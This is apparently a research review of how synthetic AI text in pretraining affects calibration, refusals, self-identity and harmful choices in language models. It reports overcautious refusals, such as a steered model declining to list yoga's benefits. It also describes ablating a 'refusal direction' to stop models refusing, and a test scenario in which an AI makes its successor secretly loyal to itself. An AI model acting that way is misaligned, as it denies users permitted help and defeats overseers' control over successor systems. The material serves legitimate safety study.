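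Researchers disagree about whether larger models tolerate more synthetic text. Dohmatob and colleagues predict that larger models tolerate less when synthetic text differs greatly from real text, at least while training examples outnumber parameters, as tokens usually do in language models. Kang and colleagues found a slight tendency in that direction. As models grew, training on 67% rephrased text became a little worse than training on 33%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite from runs of about a trillion tokens. The best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. Because 25% was the highest share tested for the larger model, its optimum may be higher. In those runs, the alternative to synthetic text was repeating the same web text more often, which helps less each time.

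In a small experiment, Myakala and colleagues could not reproduce any loss of accuracy from contamination, but they say results at this scale are inconclusive.

### What loss and benchmarks leave out

We can learn little about honesty, calibration or refusals from these experiments, because few researchers measured them. Kang and colleagues list the lack of in-depth safety evaluation among their study's limitations. *The FineWeb Datasets* tested its models only on academic benchmarks, and neither study went beyond base models.

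A rare behaviour can change with little effect on average loss, and small changes are especially hard to detect because the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the shift. Suppose that people hedge 10% of their answers to some kind of question. If a model hedges 11% of the time, its average loss at the word that determines whether it hedges rises by 0.0005. If it hedges 15% of the time, the loss there rises by 0.011. With one such word in every 1,000 tokens, even the larger shift adds only about 0.00001 to the average loss over all tokens. When Kang and colleagues used smaller runs to predict the loss of their 200-billion-token runs, their average error was 0.41%. For a loss of around 3, that error is about a thousand times as large as the effect of the shift to 15%.

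Benchmarks can also miss the same shift because they don't test for it. The twelve that Niklaus and colleagues used cover knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and mathematics. They include no harmful requests or questions about how confident the model is.

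## How synthetic text changes calibration

Synthetic text can make a model more certain of its wrong answers without changing its accuracy. A single figure such as expected calibration error measures this change poorly because it mixes temperature (how confident the model is overall) with discrimination (whether the answers it is surer of are more often right).

Rescaling can correct temperature after training. A temperature T turns the probabilities p_i of the possible answers into

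p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them apart. Suppose a model answers questions with two options. It is 90% confident in half of its answers, but only 75% of those are right, and it is 80% confident in the other half, but only 67% of those are right. Setting T to 2 lowers the 90% confidence to 75% and the 80% confidence to 67%, which removes the overconfidence without changing any answer.

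Rescaling generally can't repair poor discrimination. A model that is equally confident in every answer can have an ECE of 0, even though its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a model with equal confidence in every answer and 1 for a model that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

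### Why a model's own samples should not change it

It may seem obvious that a model trained on its own output must become surer of itself. But if the output consists of exact samples from the model's distribution p, cross-entropy training has no systematic effect. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of log p(y) for each sampled text y, and the average of that gradient is zero:

Σ_y p(y) · ∇log p(y) = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0

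The last steps hold because probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the parameters are.

With two answers the cancellation is easy to see. If a model gives A a probability p, a training example with answer A pushes the log-odds of A up in proportion to 1 − p, and an example with answer B pushes them down in proportion to p. If a fraction q of the examples say A, the average push is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

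When p is 0.6, exact sampling gives q = 0.6, so the average push is zero. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, q is 1 and the push is 0.4.

Developers rarely sample exactly from a model's distribution. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, often 0.95. When one token has a probability of 0.95 or more, the method always picks it, so q exceeds p and the model becomes more confident.

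The argument also fails if the model trains repeatedly on the same sample. After the first pass, the model has changed, so the sample no longer comes from the current model. A second pass makes the same answer more likely again, whereas a fresh sample might have favored a different one. Enough passes would make the model nearly certain of whichever answer it sampled.

### Five rounds of self-training

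*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested both explanations on Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, with top-p sampling at 0.95. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own answers for two passes and used the resulting model in the next round. They ran five rounds with each of three random seeds and tested every model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

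The starting model had an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of only 57%, so almost anything that made it less confident would have lowered its ECE. The researchers therefore chose a temperature that calibrated the starting model, about 10.5 on average, and applied the same temperature to the later models. Drift is average confidence minus accuracy after this rescaling.

After five rounds, accuracy had fallen only from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, but confidence had risen by 0.049. Discrimination got worse among the most confident answers, with accuracy on the top fifth of questions by confidence falling from 0.867 (104 of 120) to 0.800 (96 of 120). This barely changed AUROC, which gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer.

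The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They also tracked entropy, a measure of how much the model's answers to the training questions varied.

| Training procedure | Entropy kept per round | Drift after five rounds | Accuracy on most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 80% | +0.049 | 0.800 |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one seed) | 86% | +0.026 | Not reported |
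| Two passes over half of the answers | 88% | −0.003 | 0.817 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94% | −0.017 | 0.844 |
| One pass, exact sampling (one seed) | 100% | −0.073 | Not reported |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers | 131% | −0.190 | 0.881 |

The entropy figures support the zero-gradient argument. With one pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last. Truncation also reinforced itself, as the share of steps at which one token had a probability of at least 0.95 rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds.

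Two passes over half of the answers and one pass over all of them both nearly removed the drift. Because these involve the same amount of training, the original overconfidence may have come from the amount of training as much as from repetition. Calibration can also change when output entropy stays flat, since the model with flat entropy still became underconfident on the multiple-choice test.

Reference answers, which came with the question datasets, caused the largest drift. Mixing in real data, which researchers often recommend to prevent model collapse, protected the model's most confident answers but left the model underconfident by 19 points. Accuracy was 0.569, so testing accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

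Rescaling the models' predictions once per round repaired most of this shift. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that restored the average entropy of the calibrated starting model's predictions on the test questions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For the models trained partly on reference answers, this lowered ECE from 0.192 to 0.074, slightly better than the 0.078 they got when they used the right answers to choose the temperature. For the standard procedure, ECE was 0.090 with or without the new temperature, so rescaling had little to repair. Rescaling also can't restore the accuracy lost among the models' most confident answers.

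The study was meant to show that calibration gets worse before accuracy does, but only one of the three seeds supported this, and accuracy did not clearly fall in any run. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that calibration fails first, but it covers only fine-tuning. It also wrongly describes a well-known collapse study as a study of image generation, when that study included language models.

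All of this evidence concerns fine-tuning a chat model on its own answers. Web pretraining differs because the model starts from random parameters, the synthetic text comes from other models, and human text makes up most of the corpus.

### The effect of a small share of web text

Kalai and colleagues' argument about cross-entropy loss implies that pretraining calibrates a model to its corpus rather than to the truth. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this extends to a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers, regardless of wording, when the necessary adjustments are easy to learn. Pretraining will therefore make a model overconfident if synthetic text makes the corpus more one-sided than the truth.

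The size of this effect depends on how the synthetic text was sampled. Suppose that, for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time, and human text gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. If a language model that has learned these proportions writes the synthetic text at a temperature of 0.7, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.78, so A appears in 64% of the synthetic answers. The table shows the probability that the next model learns for A.

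| Context share | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Always the most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.601 | 0.608 |
| 10% | 0.604 | 0.640 |
| 50% | 0.620 | 0.800 |

At a temperature of 0.7, a 10% share makes the model overconfident by 0.4 percentage points. No share could make it overconfident by 5 points, because even a fully synthetic corpus would raise its confidence only to 0.64. For any question with two answers, sampling at 0.7 adds at most about 8 points to the more common answer, so a 10% share adds less than 1 point. If the generator always gives its most likely answer, a context share of 12.5% makes the model overconfident by 5 points.

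The few per cent of AI text in a pooled web corpus should therefore have little direct effect, unless it is concentrated in particular contexts. The example treats the whole answer as one choice. Real models apply the sampling temperature to each token, so a longer answer can become more or less one-sided than in the example.

The effect could grow over successive generations of models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which models with narrow, stereotyped output supply the training text for later ones, and recommends calibrating the models that generate data. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, sampled at temperature 0.7, the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.92 in five generations. If 90% of the text in every generation is human, the probability levels off at about 0.605.

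In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained models for nine rounds on continuations written by the previous round's model, with no fresh human text. For SmolLM2, a small open model, perplexity on human text rose from 13.4 to 14.8 with exact sampling, to 23.7 at a temperature of 0.9, and to 90.2 when the model always took the most likely token. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59 with exact sampling, but only to 45 at a temperature of 0.9. The sampling method matters over many rounds, but exact sampling is not always safest, perhaps because it passes on a weak model's unlikely mistakes. The researchers did not measure calibration.

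### How post-training changes calibration

So far the generator has been a calibrated model. But assistants write much of the AI text on the web, and post-training usually makes them overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models given the same plain prompts, and 0.22 for the post-trained models in the usual chat format. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training itself rather than the chat format. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same comparison.

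Open-ended questions give a similar result. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, and the post-trained models each gave between 560 and 2,061. Part of the difference came from the prompts, because the base models saw worked examples and the post-trained models used their chat format. In a separate comparison of three pairs with identical prompts, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

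Post-training also damaged discrimination in this study. A common way to spot errors is to ask a question several times and check whether the answers agree. This check had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, which is close to chance. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question an assistant had got confidently wrong, the assistant consistently repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. For such questions, the table's last column is a better guide to AI-written web text than sampling at 0.7. If human text gives a particular false answer 10% of the time and assistants always give it, a context share of 10% raises its learned probability to 19%.

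The training objective explains part of the change. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations and found that base models of all sizes were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also made Qwen3-8B's calibration worse and raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to over 0.98.

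Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee good calibration either, because it calibrates a model to the fine-tuning data, which may be narrow. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on equal amounts of two datasets. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. Alpaca harmed calibration more, which the researchers attribute to its uniformity, since a model had expanded it from only 175 seed tasks. The harm grew over three passes through the data, which fits the later finding about repetition. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so the comparison can't show that AI authorship caused the difference.

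Later training can reverse some of the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an already post-trained Qwen3-4B model on tasks that included judging its own answers brought expected calibration error down to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning on the same data. The result may also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's confidence can be useful before it starts to reason and unreliable afterwards, or the reverse.

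If post-training changes calibration this much, it may erase a small shift in the base model's calibration. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, then fine-tuned them all on the same conversations. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine models' average confidence before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was about 0.66 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.41 for models with 1 billion.

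Pretraining data therefore still affected the fine-tuned models' confidence, but less so in the larger models. The study did not vary the share of synthetic text or include reinforcement learning, and nine mixtures are few for estimating a correlation. The direct effect calculated above, 0.4 points at a 10% share, is far smaller than the 16-point rise in ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. A developer would struggle to detect such a small effect in a finished assistant.

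### Learning to sound certain

Users usually see phrases such as "I am certain" or a stated percentage rather than the model's probabilities. A model can learn these expressions from text without learning when they are appropriate.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each of the four options as a percentage. Average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format. These figures are high partly because three of the four options were always wrong, so a model that gave every option high confidence would score very badly. Post-trained models rated an answer higher when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it. The average gap was 18 points for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high".

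Training text about confidence may influence a model's stated confidence even when the text has nothing to do with the question. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) retrieved ten training examples that resembled each test question and its answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They then estimated which examples had more influence on the stated confidence. The question-related examples had more influence in about 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers based these estimates on gradient comparisons and did not check them by retraining the models without the examples.

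A model's stated confidence partly reflects its own evaluation of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations and found that a model evaluates its answer while writing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a confidence score. The stored evaluation contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A model could therefore have a useful internal signal and still learn from its corpus to express it too strongly.

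Synthetic text could shift how a model expresses confidence in words more than it shifts answer probabilities, because assistants may use some phrases much more often than people do. Suppose people use "certainly" in 20% of their answers to some kind of question and are right in 90% of those cases, while assistants use it in 60% of their answers and are right in 70% of those cases. If 10% of the answers are synthetic (a context share of 10%), then a quarter of the answers containing "certainly" are synthetic, and the accuracy of answers containing the word falls from 90% to 85%. With a context share of 2%, it falls to 89%. A model that copied these patterns would use "certainly" slightly more often and be right less often when it did. These rates are invented, and we have no measurements of them for web text.

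Correct training text can still teach a model unwarranted certainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model on 800 correct answers to mathematics problems. In one version, the model had written the answers unaided. In the other, it had seen the solution first, and its answers were shorter and contained far fewer words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". In a related test on 100 problems, showing the model the full solution cut such words from about 183 per answer to 9.

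Training on the unaided answers lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55% to 51%. Training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20%. The second set was also much shorter, so the loss of doubt may not explain the whole drop. Every answer in both sets was correct, so a filter that removed only false statements would have kept them all. Much AI-written web text also presents a finished answer without the doubts and checks that led to it.

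## Refusals and the assistant's identity

A few per cent of synthetic text has little direct effect on calibration, because human writing covers most questions and outweighs it. But before late 2022, the web held almost no text in which an AI assistant answers a user, so synthetic text can dominate that context even if it is rare in the corpus. It may therefore take less synthetic text to change a base model's habits as an assistant, such as which requests it refuses and what name it gives itself, than to change its honesty or calibration.

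### A small share in a rare context

Suppose a prompt shows a user making a harmful request to an assistant. In human text, 2% of continuations refuse. In synthetic text, 60% do. A rise of 5 percentage points counts as a change. All of these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. By the context-share formula, the change requires a context share of

0.05 / (0.60 − 0.02) = 8.6%

The overall contamination share then depends on k, which is how many times more common such exchanges are in synthetic text than in other text. The table's last column uses the earlier estimate that about 2.4% of a pooled web corpus is AI-written.

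| k | ε that raises refusals by 5 points | Refusal rate if ε is 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.93% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.009% | 58% |

A k of 1,000 is plausible. It would hold if one synthetic page in 10,000 contained such an exchange, compared with one in 10 million other pages. But the lowest thresholds are the least reliable. In a 15-trillion-token corpus, 0.009% is about 1.4 billion synthetic tokens. If all pages are equally long, only about 140,000 of those tokens are on pages with such exchanges, along with about 1.5 million tokens from the rest of the corpus. A network is unlikely to learn exact proportions from so little text, so it will probably rely on similar text written by people, such as forum answers and customer service chats.

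The 60% figure may also be too high for web text. People tend to publish the AI answers they can use, so refusals are presumably rarer on the web than in assistants' replies overall.

### Refusals before post-training

The 2% figure for human text may be too low. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused only about 3% of harmless requests.

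AI text on the web can't explain all of the base models' refusals. One of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, trained only on data from before ChatGPT's release, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. A commenter found that Pythia 12B, whose training data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13%. People often write online that they can't help with something or don't know how, and base models may learn to refuse from such text. LLaMA 1's refusals fit this explanation, since they were often short and blunt or claimed incompetence.

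These results raise the threshold in the example. If human text alone leads to a refusal 13% of the time, the required context share rises from 8.6% to 10.6%. If it leads to a refusal 50% of the time, the required context share is also 50%, or an overall share of 9.1% when k is 10. The measured rates are only a rough substitute for the formula's rates, because the models always produced their most likely next token instead of sampling.

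The two newer base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, often refused in the style of a chat assistant, so AI text may have changed the wording of refusals more than their frequency. However, LLaMA 1 was a generally weaker model and sometimes only repeated the request, so its style may have had other causes.

The prompt mattered more than the age of the corpus. Pythia refused 13% of requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the commenter added an introduction describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them. Comparisons of base models from before and after 2022 therefore need identical prompts, and even then the difference may depend on the prompt chosen.

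### Instruction data added on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, so chat-like refusals in newer base models don't show that the models learned them from web pages. Commenters on the LessWrong post quoted the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. The post tested Qwen 1.5, whose developers disclosed less, but the commenters suspected that it was trained in a similar way.

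They also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. Filtering can raise the share of refusals in a corpus without adding any. If 10 of 100 passages show someone refusing a harmful request, and a filter removes 60 of the 90 that show someone complying, the share showing refusals rises from 10% to 25%.

Recent base models without these complications are hard to find. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel that is free of radioactive contamination because it was made before nuclear testing. It notes that nobody can rule out training on other models' output for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

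The most detailed comparison of older and newer corpora concerns claims about consciousness rather than refusals. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compared Pythia with OLMo 2, whose pretraining corpus includes assistant transcripts. It used 66 pretraining checkpoints, about 90,000 continuations and searches of four training corpora. The stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations developers used later. First-person AI language became the default only after training on those conversations, about 0.6 billion tokens compared with 4 trillion in pretraining.

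The rarity of the formula is weak evidence by itself, because a phrase can be rare in a corpus and still be the most common one in a particular context. The models' behaviour is stronger evidence. OLMo 2's pretraining data included assistant transcripts, but the model still didn't describe itself as an AI by default until post-training. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn more from the same transcripts.

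### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether refusal comes from pretraining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference, which they call the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the activations of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

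Researchers took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations also pointed strongly in this direction on harmful requests and only weakly on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that post-training repurposes an existing representation. They acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger, so the result doesn't show that the base models had learned to refuse. A model could learn to recognise dangerous subjects from crime novels and safety manuals, without any text by an AI assistant.

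Arditi and colleagues also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but the LessWrong post reports that they do. It also reports tests of whether the direction causes these refusals. Removing it from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 almost eliminated their refusals, and adding it to the base models raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction produced refusals, but removing it did not prevent them. This difference would make sense if AI text in newer corpora had taught base models to refuse in the same way as assistants. But with only one older model tested, it could equally come from LLaMA 1's lower capability or from changes in how developers train models.

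Later studies looked for other parts of the assistant's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four character traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. These directions kept changing during pretraining and could still be used to steer the model after post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with the assistant persona from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models. When prompted to describe themselves, the base models then wrote mostly from the perspective of helpful people, so the association with being an AI seems to form mainly in post-training. Both base models are recent enough to have trained on some AI text, but that text evidently did not make "assistant" mean "AI" in every context.

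### Models that claim another model's name

Calling itself ChatGPT is better evidence that a model was trained on recent text than refusing a request is. No text from before November 2022 could teach a model to call itself ChatGPT, so models trained only on older text never do. But the model could have learned the name from human writing rather than AI-generated text, since people have written a great deal about ChatGPT.

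*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey, asked 102 models questions such as "Who are you?" in English and Chinese. It reports that 38 of them named another model at least once, though its introduction gives the number as 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale named another model in 77% of its replies, often ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 39%, often naming Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and a DeepSeek assistant in reply to another.

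The count of 38 is weak evidence of how often most models make this mistake. Each model received 56 requests, so one that gave a wrong name 1% of the time would have a 43% chance of doing so at least once.

The survey suggests that early models called themselves ChatGPT because their training data contained hardly any other examples of AI assistants. A commenter added that some models with pre-2022 data and no name in their fine-tuning data claim to be Siri or Alexa. We would expect this if a model adopts the identity of the most prominent assistant in its corpus, and very little text might determine which assistant that is.

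Another explanation is that developers train on competitors' outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Training on such exchanges could teach a model Claude's name along with its skills. But a wrong name doesn't prove this happened. When a reader asked whether Claude's replies in Chinese meant Anthropic had trained it on DeepSeek's output, another reader called that extremely unlikely. Post-training may have covered Claude's name less thoroughly in Chinese.

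In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 27 models were confused about their identity. The confused models' outputs differed substantially from one another, so the researchers concluded that the models were not renamed copies. They attributed the confusion to patterns learned in pretraining that fine-tuning had failed to correct. Their comparison can't rule out that a developer trained a model partly on another model's answers, because the resulting model would also have its own style.

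*STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial conversations to confuse models about their identity, found that most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both explanations predict this, because those companies' assistants are prominent on the web and are attractive sources of training data. All three studies lacked access to the models' training data, and the LessWrong survey and the 2024 study mostly tested finished assistants. The studies show that a corpus or fine-tuning set can have a lasting effect on a model's identity, but not how much text that takes.

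### Adding refusals to the corpus

The clearest evidence that refusals in pretraining text affect a finished assistant comes from developers who added them deliberately. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. The model turned moderately harmful pages into explanations of the risks, and the worst pages into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. To vary the context, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or jobs.

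They also turned some of these conversations into articles about ethics and tagged harmful passages so that a modified search method could steer the model away from harmful text. The standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while the safety-pretrained one completed 11%.

To measure how much each kind of text contributed, the researchers gave the models the same post-training, including safety examples. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. Each of the last three rows adds one kind of text to the row above.

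| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

With the tags and modified search, compliance fell further, to 8.4%. The refusal conversations alone account for 8.5 points. The second row is also evidence against the idea that filtering explains why newer base models refuse, since removing harmful text made this model more compliant.

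The refusals in this experiment were synthetic, as many refusals on today's web presumably are. But the researchers designed them to match harmful requests and included reasons, whereas an ordinary crawl contains whatever people copied from their chats. The experiment shows that synthetic refusals can make an assistant safer, but the researchers did not vary the refusals' share of the corpus in small steps, so the results don't establish a tolerance threshold.

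*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, varied the timing instead. It introduced the same kinds of text at the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, introducing the other kinds after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest base models and assistants, and never introducing them gave the least safe base model.

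A model that started on the added text after 60% of training was trained on it for half as long as one that started after 20%, and less than half as long as one that had it from the beginning. If only the pooled share mattered, the earliest start should have had the largest effect. It didn't, so the order of the text evidently matters as well. The study can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a later start always meant less of the added text.

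### Whether post-training overrides the corpus

Immediately after safety training, all of the models that Maini and colleagues tested complied with almost no harmful requests, so testing them only at that point would have missed the influence of the pretraining corpus. That influence reappeared after the harmless maths fine-tuning, when the standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 8.4%.

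*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that post-training changes how strongly a model expresses its traits but doesn't erase the underlying directions in its activations. Most of the suppression happens during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Šekrst found that post-trained models largely went back to describing themselves as their base models do when the prompt lacked the usual chat format. Behaviour inherited from pretraining may therefore matter most where post-training has less influence, such as in unusual formats, less common languages and models that users fine-tune further.

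Post-training can reverse the effect of the corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. The study bears only indirectly on how synthetic text affects refusals, because people wrote the 4chan text and the study measured toxic language rather than refusals. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

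| Stage | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| With strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering here means shifting a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. The base model trained with 4chan text was more toxic, but every correction worked better on it. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxic language represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan text.

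Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 for the 4chan model and 2.88 for the clean one. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison, since the 4chan model then had a toxicity score of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, both better than the clean model's results with strong steering. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's level.

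Including 10% 4chan text in pretraining would have looked harmful in a test of the base model alone, but helpful in a test after DPO. Stock refusals in a corpus might similarly make refusal easier to adjust in either direction, but nobody has tested this.

### Refusing too much

Many developers would welcome synthetic text that raised refusals only for harmful requests. The concern is that it could also raise refusals for harmless ones. The direct effect on plainly harmless requests should be close to zero, because the chat versions in the LessWrong post refused these no more often than the base models did.

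Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, are more likely to be affected. Suppose that these requests are refused 2% of the time in human text and 20% of the time in synthetic text. A 5-point rise in refusals would then require a context share of 28%, or an overall share of 3.7% if k is 10. This threshold, again illustrative, is four times the 0.93% for harmful requests. It would fall if a model generalised from refusing harmful requests to refusing anything that resembles them.

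The experiments with deliberate refusals found little sign that models refuse more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest one. Sam and colleagues found that models given the added text early refused slightly fewer ordinary requests than models given it later, but slightly more when both used the modified search method.

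In both studies, the refusals were responses to requests based on pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful. Web text also contains refusals of reasonable requests, which users post to complain about overcautious assistants. A model might learn from these refusals to refuse the same requests, or learn from the accompanying complaints that such refusals are a mistake.

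## Honesty and harmful choices

In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding a small share of text about AI systems reduced an assistant's harmful choices from 45% to 9%. This is the largest effect on an assistant's choices that anyone has measured from a small share of added text. The evidence on false statements comes mainly from a simulated attack, and hardly anyone has tested whether training text changes how often a model lies.

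Tice and colleagues tested a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. Science fiction and safety research on the web often describe AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. A model may learn from such text how AI systems are expected to behave, and then behave that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

### One per cent of text about AI

The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. Six language models wrote 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. About half described an AI that took a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, and the rest described one that considered the harmful action and rejected it. One model trained on the first kind and another on the second, with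 these documents making up about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining. A keyword filter removed documents that discussed AI from another model's training data, 9.3% of the pretraining text, and repeats of other documents replaced them.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test, which has 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

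| Text about AI in the corpus | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios | Benchmark average after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| 1% on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 0.46 |
| 1% on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

Stories of well-behaved AI lowered harmful choices by 36 points, and the effect carried over to scenarios the stories did not cover. Stories of badly behaved AI raised harmful choices by only 6 points, from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the other scenarios. The researchers presented each pair of actions in both orders, so a model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time. The rise may therefore mean that the model had become slightly worse at telling the two actions apart, rather than that it had come to prefer the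 harmful one.

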